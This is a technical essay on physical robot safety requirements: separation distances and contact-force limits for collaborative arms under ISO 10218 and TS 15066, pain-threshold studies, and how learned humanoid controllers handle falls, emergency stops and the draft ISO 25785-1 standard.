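"The robot never drives over a drop" therefore leaves out conditions that an inspector needs to check it. A usable version would be that the robot stops before its wheels reach any edge at least 90 millimetres high, when it drives forward at up to 0.306 metres per second, with clean and uncovered cliff sensors, on floors with at least a stated reflectivity. It would also include the narrowest gap the sensors can detect. An inspector can then check the requirement without predicting the robot's route, by reading the priority rule, measuring the stopping distance and testing the sensor on floor samples at the reflectivity limit.

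The figures are meant to exclude some cases. For example, a robot that falls off a 7-centimetre step has not broken a requirement that starts at 9 centimetres. Whoever sets the number has to decide whether such a fall could hurt anyone, such as a baby on the floor below.

Shakey's team could repaint the boxes to suit its sensors, but a robot vacuum's maker can only tell owners what surroundings the robot needs. iRobot's *Roomba 600 Series Owner's Guide* requires a physical barrier if the room has a balcony. The barrier is like a factory fence, but it keeps the robot away from a hazard rather than keeping people away from the robot.

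None of the four rules is about people, so the robot treats an ankle like a chair leg and detects it by running into it. That is tolerable for a small, slow machine close to the floor, but an industrial arm that detected people this way could break bones.

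## The collaborative arm: limits on distance and contact force

Over the past two decades, manufacturers have built light robot arms with rounded edges and built-in sensors for work beside people. The safety requirements for such an arm replace the fence with numerical limits, either a minimum distance from people while it moves or a maximum force if it touches someone.

### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

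ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published limits on distance and contact force in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that supplemented its industrial-robot standard, ISO 10218. The specification describes four ways for a person and a robot to share a space. The robot can stand still under monitoring while the person is there, or the person can guide it by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down and stops early enough to avoid contact. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person, but only below stated limits of force and pressure.

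New editions of both parts of ISO 10218 came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot as a component, and Part 2 covers its installation for a particular job. The new editions absorbed most of TS 15066, including its method for limiting contact forces, which did not change (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026).

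The revision did change what people assess, from the robot alone to the whole application, which includes the workpiece, the program and the surrounding equipment. The new Part 2 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application "can be developed, verified, and validated" as collaborative, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition. Manufacturers use the term to sell robots, and a buyer can easily take it as proof that the arm is safe.

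At a conference in 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, who leads the ISO working group, asked whether a force-limited robot handling a knife is an acceptable collaborative application, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. The arm's manufacturer cannot answer this, because it does not know what the customer will put in the gripper. A US technical report on contact testing, summarised by StandICT.eu, also warns against treating a force-limited robot as safe "out of the box".

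The manufacturer still has duties under Part 1, which now sorts robots into two classes and, according to ANSI, the US standards institute, specifies a test of the maximum force for Class I. But whoever installs the arm has to assess the whole application.

In Part 2, the annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone who claims to comply has to follow it, but the annex on contact limits is only informative, so an installer has some room to argue for other values. Both apply only to workplaces with adult workers. ISO (2025) excludes household products, healthcare and places open to the public, so the tea-carrying arm in a family kitchen would fall outside the standard even if it met every limit.

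### How far away the arm must be

For speed and separation monitoring, the harmful set $F$ contains every state in which the moving arm touches a person. The calculation for the tea-carrying arm assumed a hand at rest, whereas the standard's formula lets the person walk towards the arm. For constant speeds and constant braking, the minimum distance is

$$S=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+\tfrac{1}{2}v_rT_s+C+Z_h+Z_r$$

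Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, and $T_s$ is the time the arm then takes to stop. In the example below, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the standard walking speed DGUV gives for placing safety sensors. The robot moves at 1.0 metre per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

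| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_h(T_r+T_s)$ | How far the person walks before the arm has stopped | 0.64 m |
| $v_rT_r$ | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}v_rT_s$ | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | Allowance for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensor detects it | depends on the sensor |
| $Z_h$, $Z_r$ | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | depend on the equipment |

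The first three terms add up to 0.89 metres, almost three-quarters of it from the person's walking. Slowing the arm still helps, because a slower arm stops sooner and the person covers less ground in the meantime. If the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and brakes just as hard, the sum falls to 0.49 metres. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives 2 metres per second for the upper limbs, since a reaching hand is faster than a walking body, and this raises the original 0.89 metres to 1.05.

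The formula also works in reverse. If a sensor reports the distance $d$ to the nearest person, the controller can calculate the highest speed that still leaves room to stop. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give this as

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{v_h^2+(aT_r)^2+2a(d-C)}-aT_r-v_h$$

where $a$ is the braking deceleration and $C$ now covers all the allowances together. They used a braking deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and an allowance of 25 centimetres. With those values and a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the arm may move at about 1 metre per second when the person is 1.5 metres away. It has to slow to 0.56 when they are 1 metre away, and to be at a standstill by 49 centimetres.

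Those numbers make it hard for an arm to get any work done beside a person. In a simulation of just over four hours with recorded human movements, an arm under the standard rule completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, while an arm under a newer filter completed 994. The filter uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap between the person and the arm. It can also steer the arm around the person, whereas the standard rule only slows the arm along its path. These detours took the arm off its route and could bring it into contact with other equipment. A second version of the filter limits the detours and reduced the average deviation by 63 percent.

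The gain depends on a weaker assumption about people. The prediction holds the person's acceleration constant while the arm brakes, so the 25-centimetre allowance has to cover any sudden change. Someone who stumbles towards the arm could use up the whole allowance.

### How fast the arm may hit someone

If the job involves contact, the requirement limits the contact force. This force peaks almost immediately, before the arm can detect the contact and stop, so the arm has to be moving slowly enough before it makes contact.

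TS 15066 calculates that speed by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass $m_R$, the body part has an effective mass $m_H$, and the spring is the tissue, with stiffness $k$. The robot arrives at speed $v$ relative to the body part and compresses the tissue until both move together. Zanella and colleagues show that the tissue has then absorbed an energy of

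$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

A spring under force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. If $F$ is the highest acceptable force, the absorbed energy must not exceed this amount, which gives

$$v\le\frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

The result is the same whether the arm bounces off or keeps pushing, because the tissue has already passed its greatest compression by then. But the formula covers only this first peak, so the controller also has to limit how hard the arm presses afterwards.

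The standard sets the robot's effective mass at half the mass of its moving parts, plus the load. Zanella and colleagues calculate this as 5.545 kilograms for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, without a gripper. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) quotes a force limit of 140 newtons for the chest, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. TS 15066 allows twice the force in a brief impact, so $F$ becomes 280 newtons. The two effective masses give a reduced mass $\mu$ of 4.87 kilograms, so the arm may hit the chest at up to 0.80 metres per second.

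In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) give an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms for the hand and state its contact limit as an energy, 0.49 joules. Their limit for the chest is 1.6 joules, which matches 280 newtons. For the hand, the reduced mass $\mu$ is only 0.54 kilograms, and the arm may hit it at up to 1.35 metres per second, because a light hand is knocked aside before its tissue absorbs much energy.

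This advantage disappears if the hand is lying on a table and cannot move. The doubling for brief impacts no longer applies, and Zanella and colleagues argue that the calculation should also treat a trapped body part as infinitely heavy, which TS 15066 does not do. The table shows the resulting limits for the same arm.

| Body part | Free to move, brief impact | Trapped, TS 15066 masses | Trapped, treated as immovable |
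|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.80 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Hand | 1.35 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 0.21 m/s |

The choice of model barely matters for the chest, because a 40-kilogram mass hardly moves, but it makes a threefold difference for a hand on a table. Trapped hands are an obvious danger in assembly work, and the stricter model seems right for them because a hand against a tabletop does not recoil like a free mass of 0.6 kilograms.

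Published speed limits also differ for free contacts. For this arm and the same mass estimate, Zanella and colleagues' figures give limits of about 0.88 metres per second for the chest and 2.0 for the hand. One likely reason is that a designer can start from either the force limits or the pressure limits. An inspector therefore needs to know both the speed limit and which calculation produced it.

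### Measuring where pain begins

TS 15066 sets its limits at the onset of pain rather than injury. Part of the evidence came from a University of Mainz study, described in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, which tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body. A rigid frame held each participant in position while a machine pressed a probe against the skin with steadily increasing force until the pressure became painful. A film on the probe recorded the pressure.

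Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, but a tenth of the participants felt pain at 35 newtons or less, and another tenth felt none below 102. The chewing muscle in the cheek was much more sensitive, with a median of 15 newtons. In 12,047 measurements, the researchers observed 16 small bruises.

These measurements supported only some of the limits. They used a small, fairly hard probe, pressed slowly, but robots also strike people, often with blunt surfaces. ISO estimated the other limits from the literature and regarded them as preliminary, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a later study led by the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg.

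The Fraunhofer team tested 112 people at 28 points on the body, using both impacts and slow pressing. In the impact tests, a pendulum struck each participant at slightly higher speeds each time until they said it hurt. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles. For blunt contacts, the ratio of the impact limit to the pressing limit ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body, so the specification's factor of two is too lenient for some body parts and too strict for others.

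The experiments have several gaps:

- The limits apply to the tested points, but sensitivity varies even within a small area of skin.
- The doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle, so the team estimated its limits from those for the temple.
- Both studies selected healthy adults of working age. DGUV cautions that the Mainz results do not readily transfer to sick people, and neither study covers children.
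- Participants judged their own pain, and some may have stopped too early or too late.

The Fraunhofer team set its limit at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, as TS 15066 does for slow pressing. About three-quarters of people would therefore feel at least slight pain from a contact exactly at the limit, so the limit is "below the pain threshold" only for fairly tolerant people.

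None of the Fraunhofer tests injured anyone, and earlier studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. The team expects pain limits to make robots slow, and asks whether future standards should allow loads up to the onset of slight injury. Because the permitted speed rises in proportion to the permitted force, tripling the force limit would let the arm hit a trapped hand at 0.63 metres per second instead of 0.21. Workers would suffer more pain and might be bruised, so they should have a say in that decision.

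### Why the limits work for any controller

Like the fence, both formulas work for any controller, because they contain only speeds, times, distances, masses and properties of the human body.

Thumm and colleagues use this in a safety filter called SARA shield, which sits between any controller and the motors. It repeats the following steps about 170 times a second:

1. It takes the next small step of the movement that the controller proposes and adds a braking manoeuvre to the end.
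2. It calculates the space the arm could occupy during this time and the space each part of a person could reach at up to 1.6 metres per second.
3. If the two spaces do not overlap, or if the arm's energy would be below the limit in any contact that could occur, the arm takes the step.
4. Otherwise, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The arm starts at rest and always has a checked way to stop, so it stays safe from one step to the next. This assumes that a stationary arm is safe and that the sensors locate people within a known error.

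In collision tests with a force-measuring device, covering five body parts and four tool shapes, every reading stayed within its limit. But the team entered the person's position by hand, so the tests show that the filter slows the arm correctly when given that position, not how reliably it would detect the person.

A simpler filter in *ContactRL* (2025) limits only the energy of the gripper. A learned policy proposes a velocity, and the filter reduces it whenever the energy would exceed 0.30 joules. For the 0.93-kilogram mass used in the paper, this caps the speed at 0.80 metres per second. However, the filter relies on an accurate value for the mass. If the mass behind a contact were 3 kilograms, the arm would carry 0.97 joules at that speed, about twice the limit for a hand.

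As with the tea-carrying arm's speed cap, engineers keep such a function separate from the policy and simple enough to check completely. Gleirscher and Calinescu, in *Verification of deciding requirements*, describe a safety controller built from if-then rules, such as switching to a slower mode when someone enters the work cell. For a reasonably small model, a program can check that the controller responds correctly to every possible combination of events.

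However, the proof covers only the model, not the real factory. It assumes that the sensors detect people correctly, that the robot responds to a stop signal within milliseconds, and that the operator does nothing extreme.

### Knives, hot loads and heads

A force limit does not protect people from harm caused by pressure. A knife applies the same force to a much smaller area, so the pressure is far higher. For a trapped hand, Thumm and colleagues set the energy limit at 0.49 joules for a blunt surface and 0.02 joules for an edge. To stay within the limit for an edge, the 5.545-kilogram arm could approach at no more than 8.5 centimetres per second. The final draft of Part 2 also offered a simpler option, which treats any contact with a blunt surface below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed the arm carries 0.17 joules, more than eight times the limit for an edge.

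The usual response is to set the limit according to the tool, as SARA shield does, or to cover the blade whenever it is not cutting. An installer can also prevent contact altogether by keeping the arm away from people.

A hot load can burn someone however gently the arm touches them. BSI's edition of Part 2 notes that a small hot bolt can be more harmful than a large box of paper tissues, and ISO leaves the hazards of loads such as molten metal and acids out of the standard's scope. Keeping a distance helps during transport, but an arm that hands someone a cup of tea has to come close to them. The assessment then needs further requirements, such as a lid on the cup or a maximum temperature for the tea, which neither formula covers.

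The head needs much stricter limits than the rest of the body. TS 15066 does not double the permitted force for brief impacts on the face, skull or forehead, and the energy limit for the face is 0.11 joules. Zanella and colleagues calculate that their robot arm may hit a face at no more than about 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the head is trapped. If the controller cannot identify which part of the body is in the way, it has to apply the speed limit for the face, which is less than a tenth of the speed acceptable for hitting a person's freely moving hand or arm.

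### Getting the speed back

Thumm and colleagues measured how much work an arm loses because of its safety functions. They recorded six people doing five manual tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of its movement the arm would have completed under different safety functions, compared with an arm that had none.

| Safety function | Movement completed |
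|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still avoids contact | 59.2% |
| Limit contact energy, treating every contact as trapped | 82.3% |
| Limit contact energy, with higher limits for free contacts (SARA shield) | 92.6% |

People might have moved differently beside a working robot, but in a trial with the arm running, SARA shield reached 93.7 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for stopping at the last moment. The simplest methods therefore lost work mostly by slowing down when no harmful contact was possible, and better information about the person recovers much of that work.

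Some improvements need no information about people. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested a padded skin that triggers the emergency stop when pressed. With the skin, an arm that could trap someone stayed within the force limits at 0.45 metres per second, while the TS 15066 formula allowed 0.13. The padding makes the impact last longer, and the stop ends the squeezing. The skin protects only the parts it covers, so a bare gripper needs separate protection.

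A better estimate of the robot's mass also helps. The effective mass in an impact depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, but the simple rule of using half the moving mass ignores both. Zanella and colleagues found that accounting for them raised the average speed limit for the chest from 0.88 to 1.55 metres per second. In some postures the simple rule underestimates the mass, so the correct calculation lowers the speed limit and protects people better.

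The largest gains come from knowing where each part of the body is. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people so that the arm can speed up when they are far enough away. This puts a learned component inside the safety function, which engineers had kept simple so that they could check it. Certified tracking systems have begun to appear on the market. Parma and colleagues checked their camera's estimate of the operator's position against a radar sensor. Such cross-checks matter because a tracking error changes the speed limit. If the software misidentifies a face as a hand, it may let the arm strike at 1.35 metres per second instead of 0.15.

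## Humanoid robots at work: learned balance, falls and a standard still being written

The limits for a collaborative arm are based on the assumption that the arm is safe once it has stopped. A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, so stopping it can make it fall and hurt someone. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, counts more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. The average model is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, and nearly all the models have hard shells.

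### How a humanoid learns to walk

Genghis could walk on hand-written rules partly because it had six legs and kept at least three on the ground. A two-legged robot spends much of its walking time on one foot. Engineers now commonly train its walking controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, receives a score for the results and adjusts the controller's parameters to raise the score.

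Researchers at ETH Zurich developed much of this method between 2019 and 2022 on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They trained their 2019 policy in simulation and then ran it on the real robot. To make the simulated joints respond like real ones, they first trained a small neural network on measurements of the motors. By 2022 they could simulate thousands of robots at once and train a walking policy in minutes. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in a similar way on a single graphics card.

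The policy's inputs come mostly from sensors inside the robot. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) lists the body's acceleration and turning rate, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the angle and speed of each of 18 joints, which together make 45 numbers. The policy also needs to know how fast and in which direction it should walk. Its output is a target angle $q^*$ for each joint, which a conventional joint controller converts into a motor torque:

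$$\tau=k_p(q^*-q)-k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle and $\dot q$ is its speed. The first term pulls the joint towards the target and the second damps the movement, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ set their strengths. None of these inputs measures where people are, so the walking policy uses feedback to keep the robot balanced but does not respond to anyone nearby unless another part of the robot changes the walking command.

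In Seo and colleagues' simulation, each robot receives a new target velocity every 10 seconds. A fifth of the targets are zero, so that the robot also learns to stand. It earns points for matching the target, for raising its feet to a suitable height and for every simulation step at which it has not fallen. It loses points for leaning, crossing its feet, straying far from its default pose and changing its commands abruptly. A trial ends after 20 seconds, or earlier if any part other than the feet touches the ground. The penalties start small and grow as the trials get longer, because a robot that cannot yet stand learns little from being penalised for poor posture.

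A policy trained in only one simulation may exploit details that the real robot does not share. Seo and colleagues therefore vary the robot's mass, the floor's friction, the delay before a command takes effect and the strength of the joint controllers. They also push the simulated robots every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. *Loco-Loco-RL* varies joint properties by up to 50 percent in either direction, in place of the ANYmal team's motor measurements. The real robot then only has to resemble one of the simulated robots.

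Varying the conditions in simulation works well enough for policies to run on hardware without further training. However, it covers only the conditions engineers thought to vary, and a patch of oil or a child hanging on the robot's arm may lie outside that range. Seo and colleagues report their walking results as curves of the velocity-tracking reward, from which a buyer could not work out how many times the robot falls per hour.

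### What a fall costs in points

A walking policy can trade safety against progress, as can the tea-carrying arm that is penalised for speed near hands. Published reward weights show roughly how much progress offsets a given loss of safety.

*TeleGate* (2026) describes a policy that makes a humanoid copy a human operator's movements. The policy loses 200 points of reward when a trial terminates early, but every reward term is multiplied by the 0.02-second time step, so the deduction comes to 4 points. Copying the operator's upper body perfectly earns 1 point per second, so an early termination, such as a fall, cancels the points earned by four seconds of perfect upper-body copying.

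Suppose a walking policy is trained with the same 4-point penalty and could learn either of two gaits. With the brisk gait, the robot matches the commanded speed slightly better but falls ten times an hour.

| | Cautious gait | Brisk gait |
|---|---|---|
| Points per second of walking | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Points per hour before falls | 3,240 | 3,420 |
| Falls per hour | 0 | 10 |
| Deduction for falls | 0 | 40 |
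| Total per hour | 3,240 | 3,380 |

Training favours the brisk gait, and would do so at any rate below 45 falls an hour. If the designer raises the penalty tenfold, to 40 points, the brisk gait loses at ten falls an hour but still wins at four. In general, training accepts up to

$$\lambda=\frac{3600\,\Delta r}{c}$$

falls an hour, where $\Delta r$ is the extra reward per second and $c$ is the penalty. A larger $c$ lowers this rate, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. A requirement of at most one fall in 1,000 hours would reject the brisk gait however many points it scored. (The example ignores the points a robot misses while it is on the floor, which raise the price of a fall without changing the argument.)

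Training also gives less weight to later events. Seo and colleagues found that multiplying rewards by 0.97 for each step into the future worked well for walking. At 50 steps a second, a fall three seconds away then carries about 1 percent of the weight of an immediate one. That is reasonable for balance, where most corrections take a fraction of a second, but it only weakly penalises walking into a situation the robot cannot get out of.

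The reward weights can discourage caution. *CoRe-MoE* (2026) gives a humanoid 3 points for each step it stays up and up to 2 for matching the commanded velocity, but deducts half a point if it stands still after a command to move. Without this deduction, a robot may learn that standing still is the safest way to collect points. But the deduction also applies when it would be sensible to hesitate. No reward term in these papers refers to bystanders, so the penalty for a fall is the same whether or not the robot lands on someone.

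Daniele Pucci, who runs the Italian humanoid maker Generative Bionics, makes the same distinction in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), between a machine that is "clever on average" and one that is "safe in the worst case". Reinforcement learning improves average performance, but someone still has to specify the worst case and check it separately.

### Why cutting the power makes a humanoid fall

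For a fixed arm, locking every joint with brakes and switching off the power is a conventional safe state. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid in that condition may still topple. A standing machine is stable without power only if its centre of mass lies above the area enclosed by its contact points with the floor. A walking humanoid repeatedly moves its centre of mass outside that area and catches itself with the next step.

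If the brakes lock in the middle of such a step, the robot becomes a rigid body tipping over the edge of its foot. Treating its mass as a single point at height $h$, the distance $x$ by which that point overhangs the edge grows at first as

$$x(t)=x_0\cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With the centre of mass 90 centimetres up and an initial overhang of 2 centimetres, the overhang reaches 27 centimetres after one second. Nothing can then stop the fall except a step, which the robot cannot take with its joints locked.

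Michele Silva of the functional-safety firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Mint, that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". If a rigid, uniform body as tall as the average humanoid topples over, its head hits the floor at almost 7 metres per second. A 66-kilogram robot releases about 520 joules if its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, and some models are heavier. Most of the 520 joules would go into the floor and the robot itself, but 1 percent of it is three times the contact-energy limit for a person's chest.

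A stop button on a humanoid therefore has to start another controller rather than cut the power. Prather and Keller's report proposes a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The right-hand column adds what could still go wrong.

| Level | Response | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to everything | The robot falls wherever its momentum takes it |
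| 1 | Apply the brakes | The robot may topple in one piece |
| 2 | Curl up, whatever the surroundings | Someone may be in the smaller area where it lands |
| 3 | Look at the surroundings and move to a safe state | The cameras may miss a person, or the power may fail, unless the joints have a reserve |
| 4 | Move at all times so that a power loss would endanger nobody | The robot must know where people are throughout normal work |

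Levels 0 to 3 describe reactions, while Level 4 is closer to a safety requirement because it restricts every state the robot may enter. For example, a robot at that level would never lean over a seated person, since it would land on them if its battery failed. The tea-carrying arm followed the same logic when it slowed down early.

### Learning to stop

An operator may press the button while the robot is turning, stepping down from a kerb or swinging a box. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) puts the resulting question as "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" It defines the answer as a probability:

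$$p(s)=\Pr\left(\text{stable stance before any fall}\mid s,\ \text{stop controller}\right)$$

The quantity resembles the $V(s)$ of the tea-carrying arm, but it is a chance rather than a margin, and it assumes one particular stop controller instead of the best possible action. No one can calculate it exactly for a humanoid, so the paper uses a trained neural network to estimate it. The robot can then monitor the estimate while it works and avoid movements that it could not safely interrupt. The paper also reports a demonstration on a real Unitree G1.

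*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes Safe-Stop, a system in which the stop controller is also learned. One learned policy brings the robot to a standstill, and two learned estimates predict whether it can still do so. If the robot can no longer stop, the system can hand over to a policy for falling. In simulation, Safe-Stop brought a G1 to a stable stance from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting states. It failed in the other 6,500 or so, about one in 28, which would be too high a failure rate for the stop button on a factory arm. However, the starting states came from recorded human movements unlike the training data, so the figure is not the failure rate for a robot stopped during an ordinary walk.

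More testing can narrow the uncertainty. To show with 95 percent confidence that a stop fails at most once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 independent stops without a failure. Running that many on real humanoids would be slow and would break many robots. A simulator can run them in an afternoon, but the result depends on how well it models floors, motors and worn joints.

Unlike the filters for collaborative arms, Safe-Stop puts a learned policy inside the safety function and uses two more learned components to determine when to rely on it. An engineer can still write the rule for choosing between them in conventional code, but reading that rule does not establish that the robot will stay upright.

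### Collapsing, wheels and work cells

Some makers accept that the robot will fall and try to control how. Neura Robotics' two-legged 4NE1 weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). If it detects a fault such as a dead knee joint, it first tries to recover its balance. If that fails, founder David Reger said in a report carried by Mint, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. A vertical collapse would endanger a smaller area than toppling at full length, but this is the maker's own description, and the report includes no measurements of where the robot lands.

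Research partly supports this idea. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared controlled falls with passive collapse, in which the motors produce no torque. Passive collapse caused the highest accelerations and joint forces, with several peaks above 400 newtons. *SafeFall* (2025) pairs a program that predicts unavoidable falls with a policy that lengthens the impact, spreads the force and protects fragile parts. Its tests on a full-sized robot included a fall at a running speed of 3 metres per second.

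These experiments measure damage to the robot, but a fall that protects the robot may endanger a bystander. A robot that throws out an arm to break its fall could hit someone whom its falling body would have missed. The robot also needs power to carry out a learned fall, and its power may have failed.

*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) fitted a life-size humanoid with soft protectors and made it slip, trip and lose power. The robot survived more than thirty consecutive falls without visible damage, and the protectors reduced the area of its surface under very high pressure by 79 percent. Padding probably also softens a blow to a person, but it does not make the robot lighter, so someone caught underneath would still have to get out from under its full weight.

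Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, avoids the problem by giving its robots wheels instead of legs. The battery and electronics sit low in the base, and co-founder Yuzhe Qin says of the robot, "It will not fall." The physics mostly bears this out, and an inspector can check it with a scale and a tape measure. The robot stays upright without power as long as

$$m_r\,b>m_l\,d$$

where $m_r$ is the robot's mass, $b$ is how far its centre of mass lies inside the edge of the base, $m_l$ is the mass of the load and $d$ is how far the load hangs outside the edge. A 90-kilogram robot with $b$ at 30 centimetres can hold a 20-kilogram box 1 metre beyond the edge, but tips over if it reaches out to 1.4 metres. Hard braking and sloping floors reduce the margin. So "will not fall" needs a maximum load, reach, slope and deceleration attached to it. The price is that the robot cannot climb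 stairs. Wheels also don't help a robot that balances on only two of them, because it falls without power just as a walking one does.

The third and oldest answer is to enclose the robot. Agility Robotics' humanoids at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to the same report. The argument for fencing in the Unimate also applies to humanoids, but the enclosure has to be larger. A humanoid's reachable region $W$ covers the whole floor area it can walk on, plus a margin as wide as the robot is tall, or wider if it falls with its arms stretched out. The barrier also has to withstand the robot falling against it.

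Sensors can replace the barrier only if the robot can stop reliably. For example, a humanoid might walk at 1 metre per second, react in 0.1 seconds and need another second to reach a stable stance. The separation formula for collaborative arms would require it to start stopping while an approaching person is still 2.36 metres away, before any allowance for sensor errors. If the stop fails and the robot topples towards the person, it can reach another 1.6 metres. That brings the total to about 4 metres, and few factory aisles have that much room.

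Of these answers, the work cell and the wide wheeled base have the best evidence, because the arguments for them hold for any policy. Controlled collapse might eventually let two-legged robots work outside a cell, but someone first has to measure what happens to a person, or at least a dummy, standing next to a robot as it collapses.

### ISO 25785-1

Prather and Keller found that existing robot safety standards assume, often implicitly, that a robot's base is fixed or stable without power. One US standard for mobile robots, R15.08-1, doesn't exclude legged robots. It requires stable operation during travel, but the only cause of tipping it covers is a load that is too heavy or too far out. The study group concluded that, without an agreed test, each manufacturer has to prove on its own that its robot is safe enough. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*,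 reviewed 121 studies and likewise found that standards lag behind the technology.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The title does not include the word "humanoid". Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is because the number of arms, legs and wheels varies so much. Defining the robots by their need for active control avoids that disagreement and makes the main hazard, loss of balance, part of the definition.

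The draft applies only in industrial environments, meaning workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover road vehicles, aircraft, underwater robots, floor-cleaning robots, or robots that people ride or wear. Like the standard for collaborative arms, it also does not cover the hazards of loads such as molten metal and acids.

The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. That makes sense for a machine that a person drives like a forklift. But with a policy like *TeleGate*'s, the operator supplies the movements while the learned policy keeps the robot upright. If the operator alone steers such a robot, the standard would seem to exclude it, even though a fall would be just as dangerous.

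Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a second part, on installing it for a particular job, will follow. This split matters more for a humanoid than for a collaborative arm, because the customer also decides where the humanoid walks and who works nearby. Certification under Part 1 alone would therefore leave much of the risk for others to assess.

The project officially began in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. By June 2026 the text had become a committee draft, and the committee was consulting on it. A draft for wider comment and a final vote normally follow. Franklin gave a target of about May 2028, 36 months after the start, which she called fast for a standard.

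Humanoid robots are arriving before their safety standard is finished. Counterpoint Research projects shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News. A buyer who wants to use one beside workers before 2028 has to combine the general machinery standards, the relevant parts of the collaborative-arm standard, and the maker's own tests.

Testing humanoids will remain difficult after the standard is published. Prather and Keller note that a humanoid's reaction depends so heavily on its control software that each new combination of task, robot and surroundings may need testing, which makes the number of possible tests impractically large. A standard can reduce that number by fixing the operating conditions. For example, it might require that a robot on a wet floor of stated friction fall no more than a stated number of times in 10,000 pushes, each changing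 its speed by half a metre per second. Two laboratories testing the same robot could then expect the same result.

### Homes, and a draft standard in China

ISO 25785-1 excludes homes because its protective measures can depend on workplace conditions, including adult workers, training and someone in charge of the floor. Floor markings, for example, would not keep a toddler away from a robot. For robots outside industry, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

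The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people, so it applies to a home humanoid. It asks designers to minimise mechanical instability, the main hazard of such a robot, but sets no numerical limit or test for it. Prather and Keller regard this requirement as too general and count ISO 13482 among the standards that assume a stable base. ISO has drafted a revision that widens the standard to service robots in general.

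The study group is less clear about the home. In one chapter of its report, it warns that a humanoid of more than 60 kilograms could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person after a failure. In another, it lists the top risks of general-purpose home assistants as privacy, cybersecurity, overreliance and cluttered rooms, but does not include falls. The first chapter seems closer to the truth, because people at home will be standing next to the robot without the barrier a factory can put around it.

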